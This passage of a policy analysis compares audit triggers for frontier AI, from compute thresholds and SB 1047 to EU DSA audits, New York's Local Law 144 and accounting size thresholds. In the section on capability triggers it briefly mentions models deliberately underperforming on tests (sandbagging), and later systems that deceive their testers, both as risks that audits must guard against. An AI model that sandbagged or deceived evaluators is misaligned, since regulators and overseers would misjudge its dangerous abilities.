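The first argument against using training compute as a trigger is that its link to capability is weakening. Erben and colleagues accept that compute is only a proxy for capability, but consider it the best one available before deployment. They explain that pre-training once produced most gains in capability, but that developers now get more from reasoning while answering, from data written by other models and from self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ more in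 capability than they used to. The study relied partly on informal conversations with employees because most companies that built reasoning models had published little about how they trained them.

Regulators also depend on developers' own figures. Developers would not have to give a compute estimate on the FRONTIER Act's registration form. A regulator could ask for two estimates, one based on parameters and tokens and the other on chip records, and compare them. Suppose the first is 9 × 10^25 and the second is 1.6 × 10^26. The difference might come from failed runs and experiments that don't count, or the developer may have left out a second training stage. This check works only for runs that the developer has declared. Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters as ways to find undeclared runs.

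### SB 1047 and the argument about size

California nearly adopted a frontier audit law in 2024, four years before the Illinois audits are due to begin. SB 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. It would also have covered derivative models if a third party spent at least $10 million modifying the original, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Under that test, the software company above would clearly have been exempt unless its fine-tuning cost that much.

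The bill would have required developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2026. They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their cost and the amount of computation used to develop them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous", so a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

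The first objection identifies a real gap, which both current US texts have. They define a frontier model as a type of "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model built only to design proteins falls outside that definition however much compute its training takes, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. This is a reason to add a rule for specialised models, but it doesn't show that the largest general models need no audit.

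The second objection is weaker for an audit of the developer, because someone who steals a model can use it for anything, even if the developer's customers only summarise emails with it. The commentator thezvi agreed with Newsom, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, that the choice of threshold was the key question. He argued that lawmakers must either require developers to build the most capable models safely or let them build unsafe models and impose restrictions afterwards. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, defended its focus on size for a different reason. He called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" whose decisions affect public safety, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

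Newsom did not hold to the objection for long. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also relies on compute.

### How efficiency moves the line

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Soon after that it falls below the EU line as well. The result depends heavily on the rate:

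| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 |

The table shows the operations needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. Even at the slowest rate shown, a developer three years from now could match it with an eighth of the compute, and the US definitions would not cover the new model.

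A compute threshold can leave out a developer's most capable model even if the developer already has an auditor. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2028 and a more capable one with 8 × 10^25 in 2030. The framework Illinois requires has to cover only frontier models, which here means only the older, weaker one. The auditor would check how the company handled that model and could ignore the newer one. A careful developer would include both models in its framework anyway.

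The largest developers may keep increasing their compute, and more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations as chips get cheaper. A fixed threshold would then cover more models that are ordinary for their time. A legislature that wants to audit every model above a fixed level of danger should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while one that wants to audit only the leading developers should raise it as compute use grows.

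Erben and colleagues favour the second aim. They recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability through compute becomes increasingly difficult. This would suit a system with few auditors, since the number of audits would stay roughly constant. However, a model able to help make a biological weapon would no longer be audited once 20 better models existed, although it would be just as useful to a terrorist as before. For catastrophic misuse, a fixed level of danger is the better target, but compute alone tracks it poorly.

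### Who can change the threshold

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department official could raise the 10^26 threshold, like the others, but not lower it. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after its final publication.

The official can raise a threshold but not lower it. This conflicts with the bill's own standard, which ties each threshold to catastrophic risk and requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. If the official found in 2029 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can help novices make a biological weapon, the threshold should be lowered under that standard, but only Congress could do so.

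The sponsors may have wanted to stop an official from extending the law to small companies without a vote in Congress. That concern is reasonable, but the financial thresholds already address most of it. A startup that has spent $200 million on AI would not need an audit even if the compute threshold fell to 10^24, because only companies that have spent at least $1 billion count as large developers. Letting the official lower the compute threshold would mainly affect rich developers with efficient training methods, whom the present rule would miss.

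The AI Act has no such limit. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or better hardware. It could raise or lower the threshold. In Illinois, only the legislature can change the threshold. The state's emergency management agency can recommend amendments in an annual report, the first of which is due by January 2029.

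### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead require an audit when a model shows a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack without help. This would avoid most of the problems with a compute threshold. The law would cover distilled models, modified free models and efficiently trained models that had such an ability, and nobody would need to revise the threshold as training methods improved.

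A trigger based on a model's abilities requires someone to test the model first. If the developer does it, a company with a reason to avoid an audit decides how thorough the tests are. Testers can miss an ability by writing poor instructions, withholding useful tools or stopping too early. A model may also deliberately underperform, a behaviour called sandbagging, which the Code of Practice requires signatories to guard against. If outsiders test every model, every developer faces an outside examination, including those the trigger was supposed to exempt. Testing also requires a trained model, so the result comes too late for an audit of how the company protected the model during training.

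Lawmakers could combine compute and capability, as the EU partly does. Article 51 of the AI Act uses capability as the criterion and presumes it from compute, so the developer, which has the best evidence, must show that its model lacks that capability. An audit law could work the same way. Any developer that planned to train a model with more than 10^25 operations would have to be audited unless it could show, with outside testers present, that the model was clearly weaker than a reference model on tests of dangerous abilities. The reference model would have to stay the same, because a standard that rose as the best models improved would exempt dangerous models just because stronger ones existed.

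This would still miss a capable model trained with less than 10^25 operations, so the regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to designate individual models. The regulator would have to learn about such a model from a customer, a researcher or an employee, because the developer would have no duty to report it.

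## User numbers and type of use as triggers: two audit mandates already running

Two audit laws already in force use triggers that depend on neither money nor compute. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of any online platform or search engine that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit of certain software that employers of any size use to choose whom to hire or promote. The DSA has produced dozens of published audits, while Local Law 144 appears to have produced few, and the number missing is unknown.

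### How the EU counts users

The 45 million figure is a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust it if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) put the growth by October 2025 at only 2.7 million and recommended no change.

Providers of online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly EU users every six months, and the Commission or a national regulator can ask how they calculated the figure. When a service reaches the threshold of 45 million, the Commission formally designates it. Four months later the service takes on extra duties, including the audit. If it stays below the threshold for a whole year, the Commission can withdraw the designation, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine"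 In The EU* explains.

Someone who only reads posts on a platform counts as a user, even without an account. A search engine's users are the people who enter a query and see results. The trigger therefore responds quickly when a service grows. The fashion retailer Shein opened its site to other sellers in the EU in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024, and the Commission added it to its list two months later. Under a test like Illinois's, which is based on the preceding calendar year, Shein might not have been covered until 2025.

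The most important dispute over how to count users involved Zalando, a German online shop that displays its own goods alongside those of other sellers. Only the other sellers' listings make it a platform under the DSA. Zalando had reported more than 83 million monthly users, but it argued that the Commission should count only those who had seen other sellers' listings, which would have put it below the threshold. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the designation. It ruled that the Commission could count all the users because Zalando could not show which ones had seen only its own goods.

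The same principle would help with the federal spending test in the FRONTIER Act. A developer that couldn't separate the cost of training models from the cost of serving customers would have to count the full cost of the data centre. Developers would then have a reason to keep good records, rather than gaining from vague ones as they do when they make their own estimates.

### ChatGPT's designation

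On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the list, which then had 28 services. The Commission considered ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

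OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. The distinction made no difference for ChatGPT, but it could for a smaller rival. A chatbot with 60 million monthly EU users, 30 million of whom use its web search, would be well below the threshold if only search users count. A chatbot that never searched the web and never published its users' content might not be a search engine or a platform, in which case the audit duty would not apply however many users it had.

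The extra duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The first 19 services were designated in April 2023 and published their audits about nineteen months later, in late 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028, a few months after the Illinois audit duty begins.

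The two audits would examine different things. Under the DSA, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and to users' well-being, and effects on elections and public security. The auditor checks whether OpenAI has done so for the designated service. Illinois's auditor will check OpenAI's catastrophic-risk framework.

User numbers suit the DSA because most of the harms it addresses grow with a service's audience. For catastrophic risk, they have the same weakness as revenue, because they miss models used only inside a laboratory. They also miss a developer whose models reach people through other companies' apps, since each app counts its own users.

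### How a platform appoints its auditor

Under Article 37 of the DSA, a designated service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and it chooses the auditor. The auditor assesses whether the service complies with the duties in the Act's third chapter, such as handling complaints and reducing systemic risks, and with any codes of conduct the service has signed. The service must give the auditor access to the data and premises needed for the audit.

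Three rules limit the choice. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes them in an analysis of the first audits:

- the auditor must not have provided non-audit services to the platform in the previous twelve months;
- its fee must not depend on the result;
- it must not have audited the same platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.

Under Article 37, the first rule covers only services related to the matters under audit, so a firm can audit a platform's accounts or advise it on tax and still audit its compliance with the DSA. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many of the first auditors had existing relationships with the platforms.

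The auditor must also have expertise in risk management, the relevant technology and the subject matter of the Act. Zornetta argues that these requirements, combined with the independence rules, leave few eligible firms.

If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends specific measures. The platform must then carry them out or explain in a published report why it has not. A platform that dislikes its first report can hire a different auditor for the next one.

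### Who audited whom, and what they found

Three large accounting firms did 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). EY audited ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, Apple's App Store and five Google services. Deloitte audited Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando, and KPMG audited Amazon, AliExpress and TikTok. Of the other two, X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm.

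In the second round, only two of these 19 services changed auditors. X moved from FTI Consulting to BDO, and AliExpress moved from KPMG to FTI Consulting.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives results for both rounds. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the regime looks.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
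| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look severe because a single breach is normally enough to make an opinion negative. A service that meets 79 of its 80 obligations still fails overall. The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, but the totals depend on how the analyst classifies them. Zornetta's table for the first round lists 1,063 findings of compliance, 93 of partial compliance and 39 of non-compliance (about 3% of the total).

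The two counts agree if KPMG treated partial compliance as negative, because 39 plus 93 is 132, or 11% of the 1,195 conclusions. That reading also fits Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which says every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, even though ten of the others had no outright findings of non-compliance in Zornetta's table.

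It isn't clear how much of the fall from 11% to 6% came from better compliance. FTI Consulting had found X non-compliant on nine obligations, almost a quarter of the 39 in Zornetta's table. After X changed auditors, it received no negative conclusions. The second round also included four services that were not in the first.

Wikipedia's results are a reason for caution when comparing years. With the same auditor, it went from no negative findings in 2024 to the highest share of negative findings of any service in 2025. This is partly because the auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act and KPMG applied it to every obligation within that article, so one negative opinion could count several times.

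### Obligations under investigation

The auditors often reached no conclusion. Zornetta's table lists 110 such cases in the first round. In 57, the auditor lacked evidence, and 30 of these concerned Booking.com. In the other 53, involving AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors declined to judge obligations that the Commission was already investigating.

In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY reasoned that it could not obtain enough evidence for an opinion because the Commission might hold contrary evidence it had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised its members to take this approach. Albert suspects that the firms were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

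*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds no legal basis for these gaps. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance, with no exception for matters under investigation. Protecting sensitive information could justify redacting the public report, but not skipping the assessment. EY could not blame Facebook either, since it wrote that the platform had cooperated fully.

Holznagel's argument is persuasive because an auditor's evidence is always incomplete and others may know more. EY could have reported what its own tests showed and added that the Commission might have further evidence. Because it did not, readers learned less about the obligations that most concerned the regulator than about the others.

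The practice continued in the third round of reports, which Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, before all the reports were out. KPMG again declined to judge whether TikTok had met several of its duties, including the protection of minors. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of Shein because the Commission's proceedings were confidential.

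### How X replaced its auditor

In December 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X over, among other things, its duties to manage systemic risks. When FTI Consulting audited X in 2024, it went against the industry's advice and judged X's compliance with those duties. It was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on them.

Some of its findings were about missing documents. X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but could not produce the assessment. Others were about the substance of X's risk assessment. X had assessed how showing some borderline posts to fewer people could reduce harm, but not how leaving them online could increase it.

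X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and the possibility that the Commission would interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO, which withheld judgement on the obligations under investigation. Nothing in Article 37 prevents a platform from changing auditors after one bad report, so the rule that it must change them after ten years does little for independence.

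A change of auditor doesn't always lead to a softer audit. After AliExpress moved to FTI, FTI concluded in a 2026 report that the company had not shown its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products to be effective enough. But the outcome depended on which auditor the company chose to hire.

FTI wasn't strict about everything. It found that X met its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already preliminarily found that X breached it. Zornetta blames this on auditors' reliance on companies' own documents and processes.

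### How thorough the audits were

Holznagel's main complaint is that the auditors seldom decided what the law requires. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and its report left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle certain complaints in a "timely" way and without undue delay, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook met its own deadline, but does not assess whether 72 hours is fast enough.

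Illinois's compliance audit has this weakness by design. The DSA sets legal standards, but auditors still let companies decide much of what those standards mean. A legislature that wants an adequacy audit will therefore need to define "adequate" in some detail, or appoint a body to do so. Otherwise, auditors may turn it into a compliance audit.

The firms also did little testing of their own, as far as the reports show. The DSA gives users the right to a feed that isn't based on profiling, and campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it. EY did not mention the problem in its reports on the two services, though an auditor could probably have found it with a phone and an ordinary account. In its audit of YouTube, EY expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. If an auditor made a comparable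 disclaimer for a frontier developer, its opinion would not cover the model itself.

Auditors' standards varied as well. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit reports on eight platforms that influencers commonly use, focusing on the rules for labelling influencers' advertising. The auditors interpreted the rules differently, and some tested more rigorously than others, but they found all eight platforms compliant.

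The Commission was more positive about the first round. According to *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says* (Bertuzzi, 2024), one of its officials called the audits by and large a success and said that auditors had "diligently" examined the platforms and that many companies were already correcting problems. The Commission may have seen more than the researchers, because platforms can remove sensitive material from the public versions of the reports. It also made this judgement before two more years of reports with the same gaps.

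Even the cautious audits made some new facts public. They showed, for instance, that Facebook's threshold for suspending people who "frequently" post illegal content starts at seven violations in a year. A regulator or court can now ask whether that is too lenient.

But unfavourable findings have not always changed a company's behaviour. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors in 2025 and 2026, and Pornhub still refused to introduce site-wide age verification. The Commission, not the auditor, can impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 and AliExpress €550 million in July 2026.

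### Local Law 144 and the employer's discretion

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores job applicants' CVs. An employer may not use such a tool for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

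The audit compares how often the tool selects applicants of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

The law applies only when an employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, only three uses meet this test: relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgement.

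Suppose two companies buy the same scoring software. One gives the score 50% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 30% and experience 20%. The other gives the score 35%, the interview 40% and experience 25%. Only the first company needs an audit, although the software could disadvantage the same applicants at both. A recruiter who tends to go along with a high score can also make the official weights meaningless. Outsiders don't see the weights or how recruiters use the scores, and an employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

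Employers have good reasons to reach that conclusion. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination, so publishing a low one could invite a lawsuit. The penalty under Local Law 144 is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, so the fines can add up, but only if the city discovers the violation.

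### Counting the missing audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tried to measure compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The students could not see which employers used a covered tool, so the 95% of employers for which they found no audit did not necessarily break the law. If 200 employers used one, the 18 audits amount to 9% compliance, but if only 20 did, compliance was 90%. Some employers may also have posted audits that the students didn't find. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance" because a missing audit might mean that an employer has broken the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool isn't covered.

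The study is still strong evidence about the law's design, because even after such a large search, nobody could tell whether most employers were obeying it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has done little to find out. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The low number is unsurprising, since rejected applicants have little way of knowing that software scored them. People who wanted to complain could also have trouble, because the city's helpline misdirected most of the Comptroller's test calls.

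The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They could not confirm these because they too had limited information on how the companies used their tools. Better enforcement would have found more violations, but the department would still have needed internal information from each company to establish whether the law applied.

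### A public list or a private decision

Anyone can check compliance with the DSA's audit duty by comparing the Commission's list of designated services with the published audit reports. When KPMG studied the second round, it identified two designated services, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, that had not published an audit by December 2025. The Commission had designated both later than most, so their reports may not have been overdue. New York has no list of employers that need an audit, so nobody can make the same comparison there.

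The two laws differ in more than their triggers. The DSA covers a few dozen services, most of them owned by large companies with compliance departments, and its fines can be very large. Local Law 144 applies to any employer with a covered tool, including small businesses that may never have heard of it. A list of covered employers would not have fixed Local Law 144's small penalties or the misdirected calls.

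Frontier developers are closer in number and wealth to the services on the Commission's list than to New York employers, which suggests that a mandate for them could produce regular reports. The DSA's record gives less reason to expect those reports to be demanding, especially where a regulator has already begun an investigation. DSA auditors have also done little work on biological weapons, stolen models or systems that deceive their testers, so their audits provide almost no evidence on whether a firm could audit those risks well.

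The US texts would produce public or official lists, but each developer would first decide for itself whether it is covered. Under the DSA, by contrast, a service publishes its user numbers even when it is far below the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to designate it. If every frontier developer had to report its revenue and AI spending, a regulator could name those that need an audit.

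Legislators should be more careful with triggers based on use. The audit requirements for recursive self-improvement in Trahan's rewrite could have the same problem as New York's. If such a duty applied only when AI systems "substantially" contributed to building their successors, a laboratory, much like the employer that gives the score 35%, could decide that it needed no audit because its engineers still made the important choices.

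A use-based duty can work better if failing to report is a violation. A law could require every large frontier developer to file a signed annual statement of how much of its research its AI systems carry out. A developer that claimed to be exempt would have to give its reasons and the measurements behind them, and the regulator could send an auditor to check.

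## Size thresholds in company accounting and charity law

Accounting laws have sorted organisations by size for decades, and they cover many thousands of companies, banks and charities. Most use revenue, assets or market value to decide who needs an audit, and some require a cheaper check for organisations below the threshold. Legislators set these thresholds by weighing the cost of an audit against the number of people who rely on the accounts. The main worry with frontier AI is a disaster at a single company, so lawmakers can copy some of these rules but would do better to reverse others.

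### Listed companies and banks in the United States

Every company listed on a US stock exchange must hire an auditor to check its accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, added checks on companies' internal controls over financial reporting. One such control is a rule that whoever approves a payment can't also record it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year. Section 404(b) requires the auditor to examine and report on that assessment, but only at larger companies.

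The main measure of size is public float, the market value of a company's shares excluding those held by directors and controlling owners. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, treats float as a sign of how closely investors follow a company. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) sets out the current rules and proposes new ones.

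A company currently needs the auditor's report on its controls if its float is at least $700 million, or if its float is at least $75 million and its annual revenue is at least $100 million. A biotech firm with a float of $600 million and $20 million in sales is therefore exempt. The SEC added the revenue condition in 2020, reasoning that much of the cost of compliance is fixed and that companies with little revenue have less money of their own to pay for it.

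A newly listed company does not need the report until it has been filing with the SEC for a year, and an "emerging growth company" is exempt for about five years after it first sells shares to the public. It loses the exemption sooner if its annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion, it issues more than $1 billion of debt in three years, or it enters the SEC's top size class, which starts at a float of $700 million.

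In May 2026 the SEC proposed a simpler, looser rule. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion would need the auditor's report on controls, and every company would be exempt for its first five years, whatever its size. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) estimates that the top size class would shrink from 35.4% of public companies to 19.2%. The companies left in that class hold 93.5% of the total float, so the SEC can argue that most of investors' money would still have the full protection.

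Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that the proposal turns an exception into the rule. Congress designed the emerging-growth exemption as a temporary concession to new companies, but the proposal would permanently exempt any company that stays below $2 billion. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports that other commenters disagreed over how much investor protection to give up to cut costs, and that the SEC is to take their views into account in its final rules.

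Audit thresholds for banks are based on total assets. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, raised them on 1 January 2026. According to Crowe's *FDIC Final Rule Adjusts and Indexes Regulatory Thresholds*, the agency's rules now require a bank to have an independent audit at $1 billion in assets, up from $500 million, and an audit of its internal controls at $5 billion, up from $1 billion.

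### The British two-of-three test

A British private company can usually skip the audit if it qualifies as small. Under *Part 15 Accounts and reports* of the Companies Act 2006, it must meet at least two of three conditions:

- turnover of no more than £15 million;
- assets of no more than £7.5 million;
- an average of no more than 50 employees.

The government raised the turnover limit from £10.2 million and the balance sheet limit from £5.1 million for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2025, but left the employee limit unchanged, according to *Changes to company size thresholds* by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

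Because the test uses three measures, one unusual figure doesn't decide whether a company needs an audit. A consultancy with £30 million in turnover, £4 million in assets and 45 staff is exempt. A property company that owns £60 million of buildings but has £2 million in rent and five employees is also exempt. A factory with £30 million in turnover, £20 million in assets and 45 staff needs an audit. It could avoid the audit by selling its buildings, paying the proceeds to its owners and renting the same premises, because it would then meet the asset condition as well as the employee one.

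Some companies need an audit whatever their size. These include banks, insurers, issuers of electronic money and almost all public companies, according to the government's guidance, *Audit exemption for private limited companies*. A bank with only 30 employees can still lose its depositors' savings, so the law bases the requirement on the type of business. Subsidiaries also need an audit unless they qualify for a separate exemption, which makes it harder for a large group to avoid audits by splitting into small companies.

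Shareholders can also override the exemption without winning a vote. If the owners of at least 10% of the shares ask for an audit in writing at least a month before the financial year ends, the company must get one.

### Charities and lighter checks

Charity law offers more options between a full audit and no check at all. In England and Wales, small charities need no outside check and medium-sized ones need an "independent examination". An auditor tests transactions and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair. An examiner compares the accounts with the charity's records, asks about anything unusual and reports whether they found any serious problems. An examination is cheaper than an audit, but it is less likely to uncover something a treasurer has hidden well.

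The thresholds rose for financial years ending on or after 30 September 2026. The figures below come from the government's *Changes to charity accounting and reporting*, and the income condition on the asset test comes from Kopic's *New financial thresholds* (2026).

| Requirement | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examination | Income over £25,000 | Income over £40,000 |
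| Examination by a professionally qualified examiner | Income over £250,000 | Income over £500,000 |
| Full audit, by income | Income over £1 million | Income over £1.5 million |
| Full audit, by assets | Assets over £3.26 million and income over £250,000 | Assets over £5 million and income over £500,000 |

A charity with a £6 million building and £400,000 in income needs only an examination, but it would need an audit if its income rose to £600,000.

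The government expects that about 2,000 charities will no longer need an audit. Another 11,000 will no longer need any outside check, and Kopic estimates they will save roughly £7.8 million a year, or about £700 each. For a charity with an income of £30,000, £700 is more than 2% of its budget.

Scotland has lower thresholds than England. It raised its audit threshold from £500,000 to £1 million for accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to ICAS's *Timing of charity financial threshold changes in England and Wales confirmed*. An English charity also registered in Scotland must follow the Scottish rules, so one with £1.2 million in income could need an audit only because of its Scottish registration.

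New York has similar tiers for charities that ask the public for donations. Since July 2021, it has required charities with annual revenue above $1 million to have an audit, and those with revenue between $250,000 and $1 million to have a lighter review by an accountant. In a review, the accountant questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, but doesn't test the charity's internal controls.

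### Counting public money

The US federal government also requires audits of organisations that spend its money. For fiscal years beginning on or after 1 October 2024, a nonprofit, university or local government needs a "Single Audit" if it spends at least $1 million in federal awards during the year. The threshold was previously $750,000. The auditor examines the accounts and checks whether the organisation followed the conditions of its main federal programmes.

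California's charity law requires an audit once a charity's gross revenue reaches $2 million, not counting government grants and contracts that the charity must already account for to the government. The state is mainly protecting private donors, and it assumes that public agencies can look after their own money.

Suppose a Californian charity has $3 million in revenue, including $1.8 million in federal grants that it spends within the year. California counts only the other $1.2 million and requires no audit, but the federal government requires a Single Audit. If all $3 million came from private donors, California would require an audit and the federal government would not. New York's test counts both kinds of revenue, so it would require an audit in either case.

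### Smoothing across years

An organisation close to a threshold could move in and out of the audit duty every year. This would waste money, because an auditor has to learn how a new client works, and would make one year's reports hard to compare with the next.

The SEC currently deals with this by using a lower threshold for leaving a class than for entering it. A company enters the top class at a float of $700 million and stays there until its float drops below $560 million, which is 80% of the entry threshold. The class below uses the same ratio, with an entry threshold of $75 million and an exit threshold of $60 million.

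The SEC measures a company's float on only one day a year, so a rumour that lifts the share price that day can bring in a company that is normally well below the threshold. The SEC has proposed to use the average price over ten trading days, drop the separate exit thresholds and change a company's class only after two consecutive years on the other side of the threshold. Under this proposal, a company with a float of $1.9 billion in 2025, $2.3 billion in 2026 and $2.5 billion in 2027 would enter the top class at the end of 2027. If its float then fell to $1.9 billion, it would stay in the class through 2028 and could leave at the end of 2029.

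Britain already has a two-year rule for small companies. After a company's first year, crossing the size threshold affects its status only if it stays across for two consecutive years. ICAEW's *Is a company or group small* points out that a company may have to check several years of figures to find out which rules apply.

This rule can treat companies with identical accounts differently. Suppose one company is below the limits in its first year, above them in its second, below in its third and above in its fourth. It counts as small throughout, because it is never above the limits for two years running. Another company is above the limits in its first two years, below in its third and above in its fourth, so it never counts as small. Only the second company would need an audit in years three and four, even if both had identical accounts in those years.

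### Keeping the figures up to date

Inflation lowers the real value of a threshold fixed in pounds or dollars every year. In England and Wales, many charity thresholds had not changed for 10 to 18 years, according to *Review of Financial Thresholds in Charity Legislation* (2026) by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's estimates of what new rules will cost. The committee accepted that inflation had brought more charities under rules meant for larger ones, and that auditors and examiners already had too much work. The government has promised to review the thresholds every ten years, and plans to check by 2031 whether the latest increases had bad effects such as more fraud.

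Ministers could make the changes without a new Act of Parliament. UK Parliament's *Charities Acts 1992 and 2011 (Substitution of Sums) Order 2026* (2026) went through a procedure in which an order becomes law unless Parliament rejects it. This procedure makes outdated figures easy to correct, but it also lets a government weaken an audit law with little debate.

The FDIC's new rule updates the bank thresholds automatically, generally every two years, and only upwards. The FDIC had complained that the old thresholds had gone unchanged for decades and had come to cover small rural banks, some of which struggled to find people with the required experience. It said the changes would keep the thresholds constant in real terms.

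But inflation explains only a small part of the largest increase. Kyle Konopasek, of the accounting firm CBIZ, calculated that $1 billion in 2005, when the agency set the old threshold for internal-control audits, was worth no more than $1.6 billion in July 2025. The agency raised the threshold to $5 billion, so most of the increase came from a decision to exempt more banks. CBIZ has an interest in the matter because accounting firms lose work when thresholds rise, but anyone can check the calculation against the official price index.

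The SEC faced the same choice with its $700 million threshold, which also dates from 2005. Prices have risen by about 60% since then, so adjusting for inflation alone would give roughly $1.1 billion. The SEC instead looked for a figure that would cover almost as large a share of the market as $700 million did in 2005, and arrived at $2 billion. It also asked for comments on $3.85 billion, which would match the rise in the S&P 500 share index. A law that tells a regulator only to "update" a threshold lets the regulator choose among such figures.

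### How bunching is measured

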